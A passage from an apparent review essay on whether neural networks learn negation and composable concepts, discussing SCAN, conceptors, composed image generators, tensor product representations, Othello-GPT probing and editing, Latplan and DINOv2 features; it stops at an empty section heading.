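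SCAN represents a concept as a set of bell curves, one for each number in the autoencoder's vector. For "suitcase", the curve is narrow for the number that encodes the type of object and wide for the numbers that encode colours, since suitcases can be any colour. To draw a suitcase, the system samples a value from each curve and passes the values to the autoencoder's decoder.

A further small network learned three operators, each from ten instructions with 20 example images per instruction. The operators combine lists of attributes, so they differ from the logical operators they resemble:

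| Instruction | Result | Closest logical expression | What the result includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" AND "suitcase" | blue suitcase | "blue and suitcase" | The same objects |
| "blue suitcase" IN COMMON "blue hat" | blue | "blue suitcase or blue hat" | Blue ice lollies as well |
| "blue suitcase" IGNORE "suitcase" | blue | "blue and not suitcase" | Blue suitcases as well |

IGNORE removes a requirement instead of excluding the objects that meet it, as "not" would. Higgins and colleagues also define AND only for concepts that specify different attributes, so "red" AND "blue" is undefined.

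SCAN's images of 50 new concepts had an accuracy of 0.79, whether the system built the concept with operators or received its symbols directly. This measure is lenient, because a colour counted as correct if it was among a classifier's three best guesses. Two rival models fell from 0.68 to 0.61 and from 0.69 to 0.37 with operators. Versions of SCAN whose autoencoders mixed the attributes scored at most 0.42 without operators and at most 0.33 with them, so most of their errors came from misinterpreting the symbols themselves.

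The operator network processes the autoencoder's numbers one at a time, using the same weights for each, so whatever it learned about combining floor colours also applied to objects. This helps explain why it could learn from so few examples, but the designers built this generality in. The autoencoder learned the separate attributes from images, whereas the operators came from labelled examples and the shared-weight design.

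SCAN's representation can hardly express a real "not". A single bell curve can be centred on blue or spread over all colours, but it cannot cover every colour except one in the middle of the range. Clark, Lerchner and colleagues (2021), in *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions*, describe a similar limitation mathematically. They treat a concept as a list that gives values to some features and leaves others open, and they order concepts by how much each specifies. In this ordering, a complement of "red" is a concept that shares no information with "red" and combines with it only into an impossible concept that contains everything. They note that a concept may have no complement or several. If colours exclude one another, "blue", "green" and "blue circle" would all count as complements of "red", though none means "not red".

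Listing the permitted values of each feature would solve part of the problem, since "not red" could then be expressed by listing every colour but red. Such lists still could not express "not a red circle". In the world of four coloured shapes, lists that permit the other three objects must include both colours and both shapes, so they also permit the red circle.

### Conceptors

Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, defined logical operators by formula instead of training them. His networks are recurrent, which means that their activity at each moment depends partly on their activity the moment before. When a signal such as a sine wave drives one of these networks, its successive states form a cloud of points that stretches further in some directions than in others. A conceptor is a matrix that describes this cloud. Where R is the matrix of correlations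 among the units' activities, I is the identity matrix and α is a setting that the researcher chooses, the conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

Multiplying the network's state by C preserves most of its activity in directions where the cloud is long and suppresses activity in directions where the cloud is short. In a network that has learned several signals, inserting one signal's conceptor makes the network reproduce that signal.

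Jaeger defined the operators as follows:

NOT C = I − C

C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

C OR B = NOT (NOT C AND NOT B)

The inverses in the second formula do not always exist, and Jaeger gives a more general version for those cases. A network with only two directions of activity is enough to show what the operators do. Set α to 1, and let one signal have a strength of 9 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Its conceptor keeps 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 of the activity in the first direction and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 in the second. Let another signal, with conceptor B, have these strengths reversed:

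| Conceptor | Kept in direction 1 | Kept in direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NOT C | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C AND B | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| C OR B | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| C AND C | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| C AND NOT C | 0.10 | 0.33 |

NOT subtracts from something fixed, which is the strict form described earlier, and applying it twice returns C. Jaeger proved that several other laws of logic also hold, including the rules that relate "and", "or" and "not". Two laws fail, as the last two rows show. "C and C" should be C but is narrower, and "C and not C" should be empty but is not.

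Both problems disappear if every entry is exactly 0 or 1, so that a conceptor keeps some directions completely and removes the rest. But another law of logic, distributivity, fails. Suppose three conceptors keep a horizontal line, a vertical line and the diagonal between them. "Horizontal or vertical" keeps the whole plane, so "diagonal and (horizontal or vertical)" keeps the diagonal. But "diagonal and horizontal" and "diagonal and vertical" both keep nothing, so joining them with "or" also keeps nothing. In ordinary logic, every object is either red or not red, but a state on the diagonal lies in neither "horizontal" nor "not horizontal".

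The operators are still useful. Jaeger used a network of ten units to recognize nine speakers from recordings of a Japanese vowel sound. He computed a conceptor for each speaker and another for "not any of the other eight". On 370 test recordings, the system averaged 8.4 errors with only the speakers' own conceptors, 5.9 with only the negative ones, and 3.4 with both. Negation therefore added information about the speakers. But the network's weights were random, and Jaeger computed the negation with a formula outside the network.

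In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026) use almost the same formula for "not" with representations that they train. Their system distinguishes valid from invalid inferences involving negated phrases far better than ordinary vectors do, but it learned from text.

### Multiplying and dividing probabilities

An image generator can be described by the probability it gives to each possible image. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, trained separate networks for concepts such as a colour or a position and combined them by arithmetic on these probabilities. If p(x|c) is the probability of image x under the network for concept c, the rules are, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

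c₁ and c₂: p(x|c₁) × p(x|c₂)

c₁ or c₂: p(x|c₁) + p(x|c₂)

c₂ and not c₁: p(x|c₂) / p(x|c₁)^α

Multiplication favours images that are likely under both networks, and addition favours images that are likely under either. Division lowers the probability of images that fit the unwanted concept, and α, set to 0.01 in the experiments, limits how much. "Not" always needs a second concept, because "not red" by itself would favour the images to which the network for red assigns the lowest probability, and these are mostly meaningless texture. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022), which applied "and" and "not" to a newer type of generator, gives the example that the negation of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise.

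Du and colleagues asked for an object at a given position and used a classifier to check the images:

| Request | Correct position | Has the named colour |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 98.4% | 20.1% |
| Position and colour | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Position and not colour | 87.2% | 9.6% |

Negation roughly halved the share of images with the unwanted colour. Combining several negations worked better. When the researchers excluded four colours at once, 98.2 percent of the images had the fifth.

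The formulas do not fit together as logic requires. "Red and red" squares the probabilities, which makes typical red images more dominant, much as "C and C" narrows a conceptor. With α = 1, "not (not c₁ and not c₂)" becomes

1 / [(1/p(x|c₁)) × (1/p(x|c₂))] = p(x|c₁) × p(x|c₂),

which is the formula for "and", though logically the expression means "c₁ or c₂". The rules can still produce sensible images, but someone who nests them cannot count on the result meaning what the same expression means in logic.

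Combining even two models with a single "and" can fail. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) studies diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Suppose one model produces scenes with a single object at the lower left and another produces scenes with a single object at the upper right. Multiplying the two models' probabilities, which is meant to give scenes with both objects, gives those scenes a probability of zero, because each model only produces scenes with one object.

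A common alternative is to multiply the models and divide by a third that describes images in general. Bradley and colleagues show that the choice of this third model decides the result. In a small example, let each location be empty or full. The left model fills the left location 99 percent of the time and the right location 1 percent of the time, independently, and the right model does the reverse. The table compares division by a model of empty scenes, which fills each location 1 percent of the time, with division by the average of the left and right models:

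| Scene | Left model | Right model | Product divided by empty-scene model | Product divided by average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 49% |
| Left object only | 98% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| Right object only | 0.01% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Both objects | 1% | 1% | 98% | 49% |

Dividing by the empty-scene model isolates what each model adds to the background, and the two additions do not interfere. Dividing by the average instead produces an empty scene as often as a scene with both objects. Bradley and colleagues observed something similar in trained models. They could combine several objects with an empty background before the images deteriorated. The method failed with a background model of single objects in random places, and requests for many objects often produced none. When they trained the models on scenes with up to five objects and used a matching background model,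 they could generate scenes with more than five, though with visible flaws.

They proved that the method works when each concept changes its own part of the image and the rest of the image keeps the same distribution as the background. These parts can be color channels as well as regions. A digital image stores separate red, green and blue values for each pixel, and yellow objects differ from a grey background mainly in the blue values. Yellow combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta, whose blue values resemble the background's, but not with red, green, brown or grey.

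Two concepts do not by themselves determine what combining them with "and" should produce. Taken literally, "one object, at the left" and "one object, at the right" contradict each other. A scene with both objects is a sensible answer only if the researcher wants to keep each object's location and drop the requirement that it be alone. Bradley and colleagues therefore define a correct combination relative to the features of each model that the researcher wants to preserve.

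### Letters and their positions

SCAN, conceptors and image generators all combine concepts through rules that come from outside the network being studied. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked instead for a combining rule that networks had developed in training. They asked how a network stores a list of letters in one vector, which requires binding each letter to its position.

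The proposed rule is the tensor product representation, which Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, had put forward in the dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each element of the list, called a filler, has a vector f, and each position, called a role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the grid of numbers formed by multiplying every number in f by every number in r. Adding the grids for all the filler-role pairs gives the representation of the list.

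In the simplest case, each filler is one number, such as A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. Let the role "first" be (1, 0) and the role "second" be (0, 1). Then

CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3).

If both positions had the role (1, 0), CA, AC and BB would all be (4, 0). Roles that are harder to read can also work. With "first" as (1, 1) and "second" as (1, −1), CA becomes (4, 2). Half the sum of the two numbers gives the first letter, 3, and half their difference gives the second, 1.

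The same method solves the binding problem for the coloured shapes, where simple addition gave (0, 0) both for a red circle with a blue square and for a red square with a blue circle. The colours are the fillers, with red as 1 and blue as −1, and the shapes are the roles, with circle as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1). The first scene is then (1, −1) and the second is (−1, 1).

McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy a list of one to six letters, to reverse it, or to interleave it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. They used four types of network and trained ten of each on every task. Every network had an encoder that turned the list into a vector, or in one type a vector for each letter, and a decoder that produced the answer. The researchers then fitted the formula

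W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

to the encoder's vectors, where the matrix W and the vector b allow for stretching, rotation and shifting. Finally, they removed the encoder, gave the formula's vectors to the original decoder, and counted how often it produced the whole answer correctly for lists that had not been used in training.

With roles that recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97.3 percent in all 12 combinations of network and task, and above 99 percent in 11 of them. This is strong evidence of regularity, because the formula uses only 26 letters and 21 roles, while there are about 321 million possible lists. The test is also causal, because the decoder had to use the formula's output.

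A "bag of letters" formula, which gives every letter the same role, failed on all three tasks. A formula that identified each position by its neighbouring letters had 729 roles but did worse than the one with 21, so the 21-role formula did not succeed simply because it had more numbers to adjust.

The input already consisted of separate letters in order, so some regularity could have been present before training. But training must have determined at least part of the structure, because the same kind of input led to different codes for different tasks. Counting positions from the left generally described the copying networks better, while counting from the right was generally better for the reversing ones. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant, the bag of letters described them well.

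McCoy and colleagues showed that networks without built-in symbols can learn to store parts together with their positions in a regular way. Tools that describe a representation as a list of features would miss this structure if the list recorded only which letters are present. The researchers do not claim to have found the exact roles that the networks use. They had to propose the roles themselves, and roles that count from both ends contain all the information in roles that count from one end, so they would fit even if a network used a simpler code. A good fit also does not mean that the encoder multiplies vectors for letters by vectors for positions.

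Codes of this kind make some operators easy to build. A matrix that swaps the vectors for "first" and "second" turns CA into AC, and the same matrix works for any other pair of letters. McCoy and colleagues made a comparable edit inside a language model, moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The model then behaved as if it had received the edited sentence. It had learned from text, but the mathematics would be the same for a network trained without text.

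Negation requires a rule for applying "not" as well as parts that can be rearranged. A network could store "not red" by putting "not" in one role and "red" in another, and its decoder could copy the phrase perfectly without being able to pick out any object that is not red. Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbolic machine had both expressions on its tape and a rule for acting on them. The letter-list networks learned something like the expressions, but copying, reversing and interleaving do not test whether a network has a rule for using "not red" to pick out the things that are not red.

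## Do world models learn facts and rules that combine?

A world model is trained to predict how a game or environment changes, so it has to use the information it stores, whereas a network that copies a list of letters only has to store it. To predict legal moves in a board game, for example, a world model needs the equivalent of a rule such as "this square is empty and the next one holds an opponent's disc". Game records can consist entirely of moves, so researchers can train a network on them to test whether prediction alone leads to facts and rules that combine.

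### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change squares far from the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next one. It was given no board, rules or information about which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorized games cannot explain this, because a network trained without any games that start with one of Othello's four possible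 opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's representation and predicts what is on a given square. Li and colleagues found that linear probes did badly at telling black, white and empty squares apart, while more flexible probes did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the best accuracy of each method in any layer:

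| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0% |
| Always guessing the most common state of the square at that point in a game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white and empty | 75.0% |
| Flexible probe for black, white and empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, theirs and empty | 99.6% |

The choice of labels matters for the same reason that single letters could not reveal the shape in the repeat-or-switch code. Let m be 1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 when it belongs to the opponent ("theirs"), and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t is 1. A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour even if the network encodes both numbers perfectly. Researchers first looked for black and white, but the network had encoded discs as "mine"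 or "theirs".

### Editing the board

Nanda and colleagues edited the representation to check whether the network uses the board that the probes find. They changed one disc by adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "theirs" on that square at every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missed legal moves and included illegal ones as errors. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.10 with one. Removing a disc by adding the vector for "empty" led to even fewer errors, with an average of 0.02.

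Li and colleagues had already made similar edits with a more complicated method, and their edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. The network can therefore use combinations of squares that could not have occurred in its training. This is strong evidence for a version of claim (a) in which the separately encoded attributes are the states of the squares.

The network probably uses other methods besides its internal board to predict moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still worked at that stage of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the board as well.

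The first layer does something that looks like negation. When a player uses a square, the layer passes this information to later moves as a vector that points almost directly away from the vector for "empty". The average cosine similarity between the two was −0.86, where −1 means exact opposites. "Empty" is thus roughly "not played". But a square is either played or not, so reversing a vector is enough, just as flipping the colour number gave "not red" in a world with only two colours. "Not mine" is harder because it covers both "theirs" and "empty", and representing a particular board doesn't require it.

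### Separate facts or shared parts

Encoding each of the board's 64 squares separately takes at most 192 vectors, one for each of the three possible states of each square. Encoding every possible board separately would be infeasible, because there are about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on artificial sequences learn a separate code for each part of their world when the parts are conditionally independent, meaning that once the earlier sequence is known, one part reveals nothing more about another. Early in training, they tend to use separate codes even when the parts are not independent and the separation makes predictions less accurate.

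Even with separate squares, "mine" on D3 need not have anything in common with "mine" on E6. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested for shared parts with the tensor product representation, treating squares as roles and their states as fillers. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It turns the network's representation into a grid of numbers B and scores each combination of square and state by

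rᵀBf.

The probe must use the same three state vectors for all 64 squares. It reached 99 percent accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each state.

Using 52 numbers per square forces some sharing, but not much. With 64, each square could have its own row of B, and Lee and colleagues point out that the probe would then only rearrange the separate linear probes. They count 56,582 adjustable numbers in their probe, 42 percent fewer than the 98,304 in the linear ones. However, telling three states apart takes only two independent vectors per square, because adding the same vector to all three states' vectors does not change which state scores highest. Counted that way, the linear probes need 65,536 numbers, and the reduction is 14 percent.

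The learned square vectors provide better evidence, because they reflect the layout of the board. About 60 percent of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with a random code for the same boards, the distances explained 24 percent, so regularities in the games account for some of the structure but not all.

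Lee and colleagues also used the shared vectors to edit the network's representation of the board. To change a disc from "mine" to "theirs", they applied the same difference between state vectors on every square, and the network's errors stayed close to zero even after several changes at once. Ordinary linear edits did equally well, so the experiment does not show that the network shares the vectors between squares, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does. A stricter test would fit the probe without any board on which one particular square is "theirs", then check whether the shared vectors predict that case.

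### Neurons that check for patterns

The network needs facts about the squares, but it also has to work out which moves those facts make legal. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for that step in single neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree to its activity in 6,000 games. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, in this case up to four in a row, about the state of any square, the latest move, or the discs that move had just flipped.

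Each path through a tree that ends in high activity becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and joining the paths by "or" gives a rule for the neuron. One pattern in their paper reads:

C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine.

These squares lie on a diagonal (rows are numbered from 0), and the pattern makes a move at C0 legal. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 percent). The other neurons may follow longer rules, respond to quantities that yes-or-no questions cannot capture, or function only in groups.

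To test whether the network uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, such as a diagonal and a row, either of which could make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the effect on positions where only that pattern was present. As a control, they measured the effect on positions where only the other pattern was present. Results were clearer for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area:

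| Effect on the legal move | All squares, target pattern | All squares, other pattern | Outer squares, target pattern | Outer squares, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly help recognize the patterns that their rules describe. But even on the outer squares, the legal move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases, so other parts of the network must also recognize these patterns.

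A "not" in the rules doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron computes a negation, because every "no" answer in a decision tree adds one. Singh and colleagues remove many of these negations by rewriting the rules, for example changing "E2 is not theirs and E2 is not empty" to "E2 is mine". A neuron can check for "not empty" by giving "empty" a negative weight, as the r − s unit did with "square".

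*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) gives clearer examples of negated conditions, from a smaller network that Zhang trained on 6-by-6 Othello. Zhang replaced the neurons of each layer with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, using a method closely related to sparse autoencoders. In the test data, one first-layer feature perfectly followed the rule "no move yet at square 27 and no move yet at square 22." Another was active until someone played at square 19. Switching it off at one early point in a game cut the network's probability of playing at square 19 from 40.5 to 21.4 percent.

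These conditions include negation and affect the output, as claim (b) requires, but all of Zhang's interventions used a single game. Such simple rules were also concentrated in the early layers. The share of features that a rule fitted almost perfectly fell from 58.1 percent in the first layer to 1.8 percent in the last, partly because Zhang's list of about 700 conditions did not contain the concepts that later layers use.

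### One rule for each place on the board

A single rule determines which moves are legal in Othello. A player can place a disc on an empty square if a straight line from that square passes through one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. The rule applies to any square and direction. Writing it out separately for every square, direction and number of trapped discs gives about a thousand patterns. Othello-GPT has more than 16,000 neurons in its eight layers, more than enough to store such a list.

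Researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 suspected that it uses one. They proposed that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are often but not always right. Singh and colleagues give one of their examples, a neuron in an early layer with this rule:

If A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

This guess is usually right, but A4 might have been legal because of a diagonal, in which case B4 and C4 would not have changed. Other neurons then have to correct the mistake. The rule also covers only these squares, so the same pattern one row away needs another neuron with its own weights.

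A student project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), found less support for rules of this kind. Maar defined a set of rules for flipping discs, each specifying a disc at the end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. Maar matched neurons to these rules and then, for each position, neutralized every neuron except those whose rule applied. If the rules were sufficient, the remaining neurons should have flipped the right discs. They did no better than a network with all of these neurons neutralized, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active anyway. Maar calls this "mild evidence against" the idea that single neurons follow interpretable rules, but notes that the test covered only one set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug.

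The two findings are compatible because they concern different steps. Maar tested how the network updates the board, while the neurons that Singh and colleagues found most important are in layers 5 and 6, which use the board to find legal moves. The evidence for rule-like neurons is good for finding legal moves but weak for updating the board.

In both cases, the rules support claim (b) but not claim (c). Zhang's features for "no move yet at square 19" and "no move yet at square 27" are each specific to one square, and the experiments give no evidence that they share a mechanism for "no".

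The best candidate for a reusable operation is a label swap in Othello-GPT's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier moves. Most of these heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's. A head that copies from an opponent's move has to swap the labels, because a disc that was "mine" for the opponent is "theirs" for the current player. Maar proposed in another part of the project that the heads do this, and measurements of their weights largely fitted the proposal. Each head uses the same copying matrix regardless of what is on the board, so the swap is a fixed map in the network's own weights.

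The swap is still not equivalent to "not", because it only exchanges two labels, while "not mine" would also have to include "empty". Different attention heads also handle different regions of the board, and a simplified version of the mechanism matched the real output for only 82 percent of discs.

The network's design may explain part of this result. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot update the board by applying one flipping rule after every move, because this would take up to 60 steps and the network has only eight layers. A network that processes moves one at a time and carries the board state forward would have more opportunity to reuse a single rule.

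### Using the board for something else

If a network trained on Othello moves has learned facts about the board, it should be able to use them for new purposes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training such networks further on small, artificial tasks. In each task, every board had a random label, 0 or 1. If a network uses what it learned about the board, it should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and across many tasks it should often give different answers for different boards.

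On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made the network better at using the board as the basis for a new task, and it had made the network worse at telling different boards apart. The trained networks were especially likely to confuse different boards with the same legal moves, which they did not need to tell apart to predict the next move.

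The editing experiments still show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board for the task it was trained on. The networks in this study were also less accurate, with a legal move as their first choice about 90 percent of the time. But the study does show that a network can learn a state that helps it predict without readily using the facts in that state for other tasks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports more favourable evidence from seven families of networks, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Several of these are best known as language models, so the results are less direct evidence about learning without text.

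Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted orbits accurately but had not learned one law that it could apply everywhere. They then trained it to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five samples of simulated solar systems. They got a different formula each time. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. This formula omits the other mass and the distance, which Newton's law includes. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions recovered the correct law in every sample.

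### Space without logic

A world model can also learn from an agent's view as it moves around, rather than from a game with discrete rules. In Fang's *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026), an agent takes random actions in an empty room in MiniGrid, a simple simulated grid world. An encoder turns the agent's view into 32 numbers, and a second network predicts the next 32 from the current ones and the agent's action. The system receives no text or rewards.

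A linear probe on the trained encoder identified which of four directions the agent was facing with an accuracy of 0.647, compared with 0.547 for an untrained encoder and 0.25 for guessing. The untrained encoder therefore achieved three quarters of the improvement over guessing. Fang also compared pairs of representations, as topographic similarity does, to see whether nearby positions had similar vectors. The correlation was 0.144 for the trained encoder and 0.029 for the untrained one. These averages come from only three training runs.

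Fang argues that better predictions and better spatial structure have a common cause, but the evidence is limited. Prediction error and direction accuracy improved together during training, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Fang removed the general trend over time. Increasing the VAE penalty in the encoder's training ruined both the predictions and the spatial structure, but it did so by giving every view the same vector, which removes all information about the views.

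The training method has a related weakness. The system predicts its own next representation and never has to rebuild the image, so it can reduce its error by moving all the vectors closer together. Even in the successful run that Fang reports in detail, the average distance between vectors fell by 93 percent. Exploration mattered too. In a world with four rooms, the agent spent less than 3 percent of its time outside the first one, and direction accuracy never exceeded 30 percent.

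The study gives modest evidence that training on movement can organize a representation by position. It does not test whether the network can represent logical conditions such as "not facing north" or "near the wall and facing east."

### True-or-false facts for a planner

The Latplan system represents negation and conjunction explicitly. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) describes how it connects an autoencoder to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Planners normally need a person to describe the world as true-or-false facts and write rules for the actions. Latplan learns both from pairs of unlabelled images that show a puzzle before and after a move.

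The training method gradually pushes every number in the autoencoder's vector towards 0 or 1, so the planner can treat each one as a fact that is true or false. Once the planner finds a solution, the decoder turns the solution's list of states back into images that a person can follow.

Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also titled *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, applied later versions to sliding-tile puzzles, stacked blocks and other puzzles. They print part of one generated action for a 15-tile puzzle. The numbered facts have no names, because the autoencoder chose them:

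- **Conditions:** not z16, and z36, and further facts ending in not z194.
- **Effects:** z60 becomes true, and z87, z125 and other facts change.

Using about 200 facts and fewer than 400 actions, the planner found the shortest solution to one puzzle, which took 14 moves.

The "not" here means the same thing for every fact, but the planner's programmers defined it, and the network only supplies the facts it applies to. The planner uses it only on single facts, so an action's conditions can include "not z16" but can't include "not both z16 and z36". The autoencoder's design also contributes to the negation, since its decoder receives every fact together with its opposite, as (1, 0) for a true fact and (0, 1) for a false one.

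The researchers also had to make the network's encoding suit the planner. The first version that wrote rules for a standard planner needed examples of every possible move and did not generalize. Later versions learn the facts and the action rules together, with a structure that forces each action's effects into a form the planner accepts. Latplan shows that a network can learn usable facts from unlabeled images when its design requires such facts, but it does not show that a network would develop the logic on its own.

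Latplan's actions are also tied to particular facts. A person would write one rule for sliding a tile up, with variables that can stand for any tile and any column. Latplan has no such variables, and adding a new object means retraining it.

A world model that gave each object its own vector and applied the same weights to all of them could, in principle, accept a new object without retraining. That generality would come from the model's design, as it does with SCAN's operators. Learning from video can also help with new combinations. Messages based on V-JEPA 2 features helped in this way in the collision task, but they described only physical properties.

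## Do vision networks represent absence, and do captions help?

Tracking absence is useful to a network trained on Othello, since a player can only move to an empty square. Photographs only show what is there, so a network trained on them has no obvious use for "not". The best evidence that one might represent it anyway comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of images. It learns, without words or labels, to produce matching representations for different views of the same image, such as two crops. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and gives each patch its own vector. Attention heads then copy information between patches.

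### Features that are active around a rabbit

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to approximate each of DINOv2's 768-dimensional patch vectors as a weighted sum of vectors from a dictionary of 32,000. Each sum can use only about eight of these dictionary vectors, called features, and their weights cannot be negative. The sums explain more than 88 percent of the variation in the patch vectors.

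Fel and colleagues asked which features help a linear classifier name the object in a photograph. In such a classifier, a feature's contribution to a category is its average activity multiplied by how closely its vector matches the category's weights. For a wide range of categories, the top few features included one that they call an "Elsewhere" feature. The one for rabbits, for example, is active on patches all around a rabbit but not on the rabbit.

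The feature depends on the rabbit being visible, not just on the kind of background that rabbits tend to have. To test this, Fel and colleagues hid random parts of an image, ran the network on the result, and repeated this 8,000 times. For each place in the image, they averaged the feature's activity over the runs in which that place was visible. The animal mattered most. When it was hidden, the feature switched off, even on background patches that had not changed, so the network must be carrying information about the rabbit to patches that show no part of it.

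Fel and colleagues read this as a conditional negation, "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest it would be useful because the classifier averages over all the patches, so background patches that carry evidence of a rabbit help when something partly covers the rabbit.

This pattern does not take much logic. Let g be 1 if there is a rabbit anywhere in the image, and let h be 1 if the patch shows part of it:

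| Patch | g | h | g − h |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an image without a rabbit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background in an image with a rabbit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On the rabbit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A unit that computes g − h works just like the r − s unit for "red and not square", so an Elsewhere feature would be a case of claim (b), a fixed logical condition. It represents the absence of a rabbit from one patch, and only when there is a rabbit somewhere else in the picture. The first row shows that it is off in a picture of an empty street, where a feature for "no rabbit" would be active all over.

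The feature might simply mean "there is a rabbit in this image", with no negation involved. The sparse autoencoder describes each patch with about eight features. On the rabbit, features for ears, fur and outlines could fill that limit, leaving the general feature active only in the background. The gap would then come from the autoencoder's limit and not from DINOv2. Measuring how far the original patch vectors point in the feature's direction, on the rabbit and off it, would help settle this.

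The evidence is also mostly qualitative. Fel and colleagues show maps for rabbits, foxes and cats, but they do not count the Elsewhere features or measure how consistently each one avoids its object. If there is a separate feature for each kind of animal, the collection resembles the Othello features for "no move yet at square 19" and "no move yet at square 27". To look for an operator, a researcher could fit a single linear map that takes each category's vector to its "elsewhere" vector, such as "rabbit" to "rabbit elsewhere", and then test it on categories left out of the fitting. Leaving some out is essential because a linear map on vectors this long could fit hundreds of unrelated examples. Fel and colleagues do not report such a test.

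### White against black

Some pairs of vectors in the dictionary point in almost exactly opposite directions. One pair corresponds to white and black shirts, and another to vertical and horizontal lines. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so these pairs are not a coincidence. But the tool is probably part of the reason, because its weights cannot be negative and the dictionary therefore needs two opposite vectors to cover a single scale such as brightness.

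In Andreas and Klein's network, messages with opposite meanings also lay roughly opposite each other, and there reversing a message did work as "not". Their decoder treated the reversed message for "red" as meaning everything that was not red. In DINOv2, the reverse of "white shirt" is "black shirt", which leaves out red shirts and everything that isn't a shirt. A shirt can't be both white and black but can be neither, whereas exactly one of "white" and "not white" must be true of it. Fel and colleagues themselves doubt that directions are the best description of DINOv2, and propose regions around typical examples instead.

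### Keeping two zebras apart

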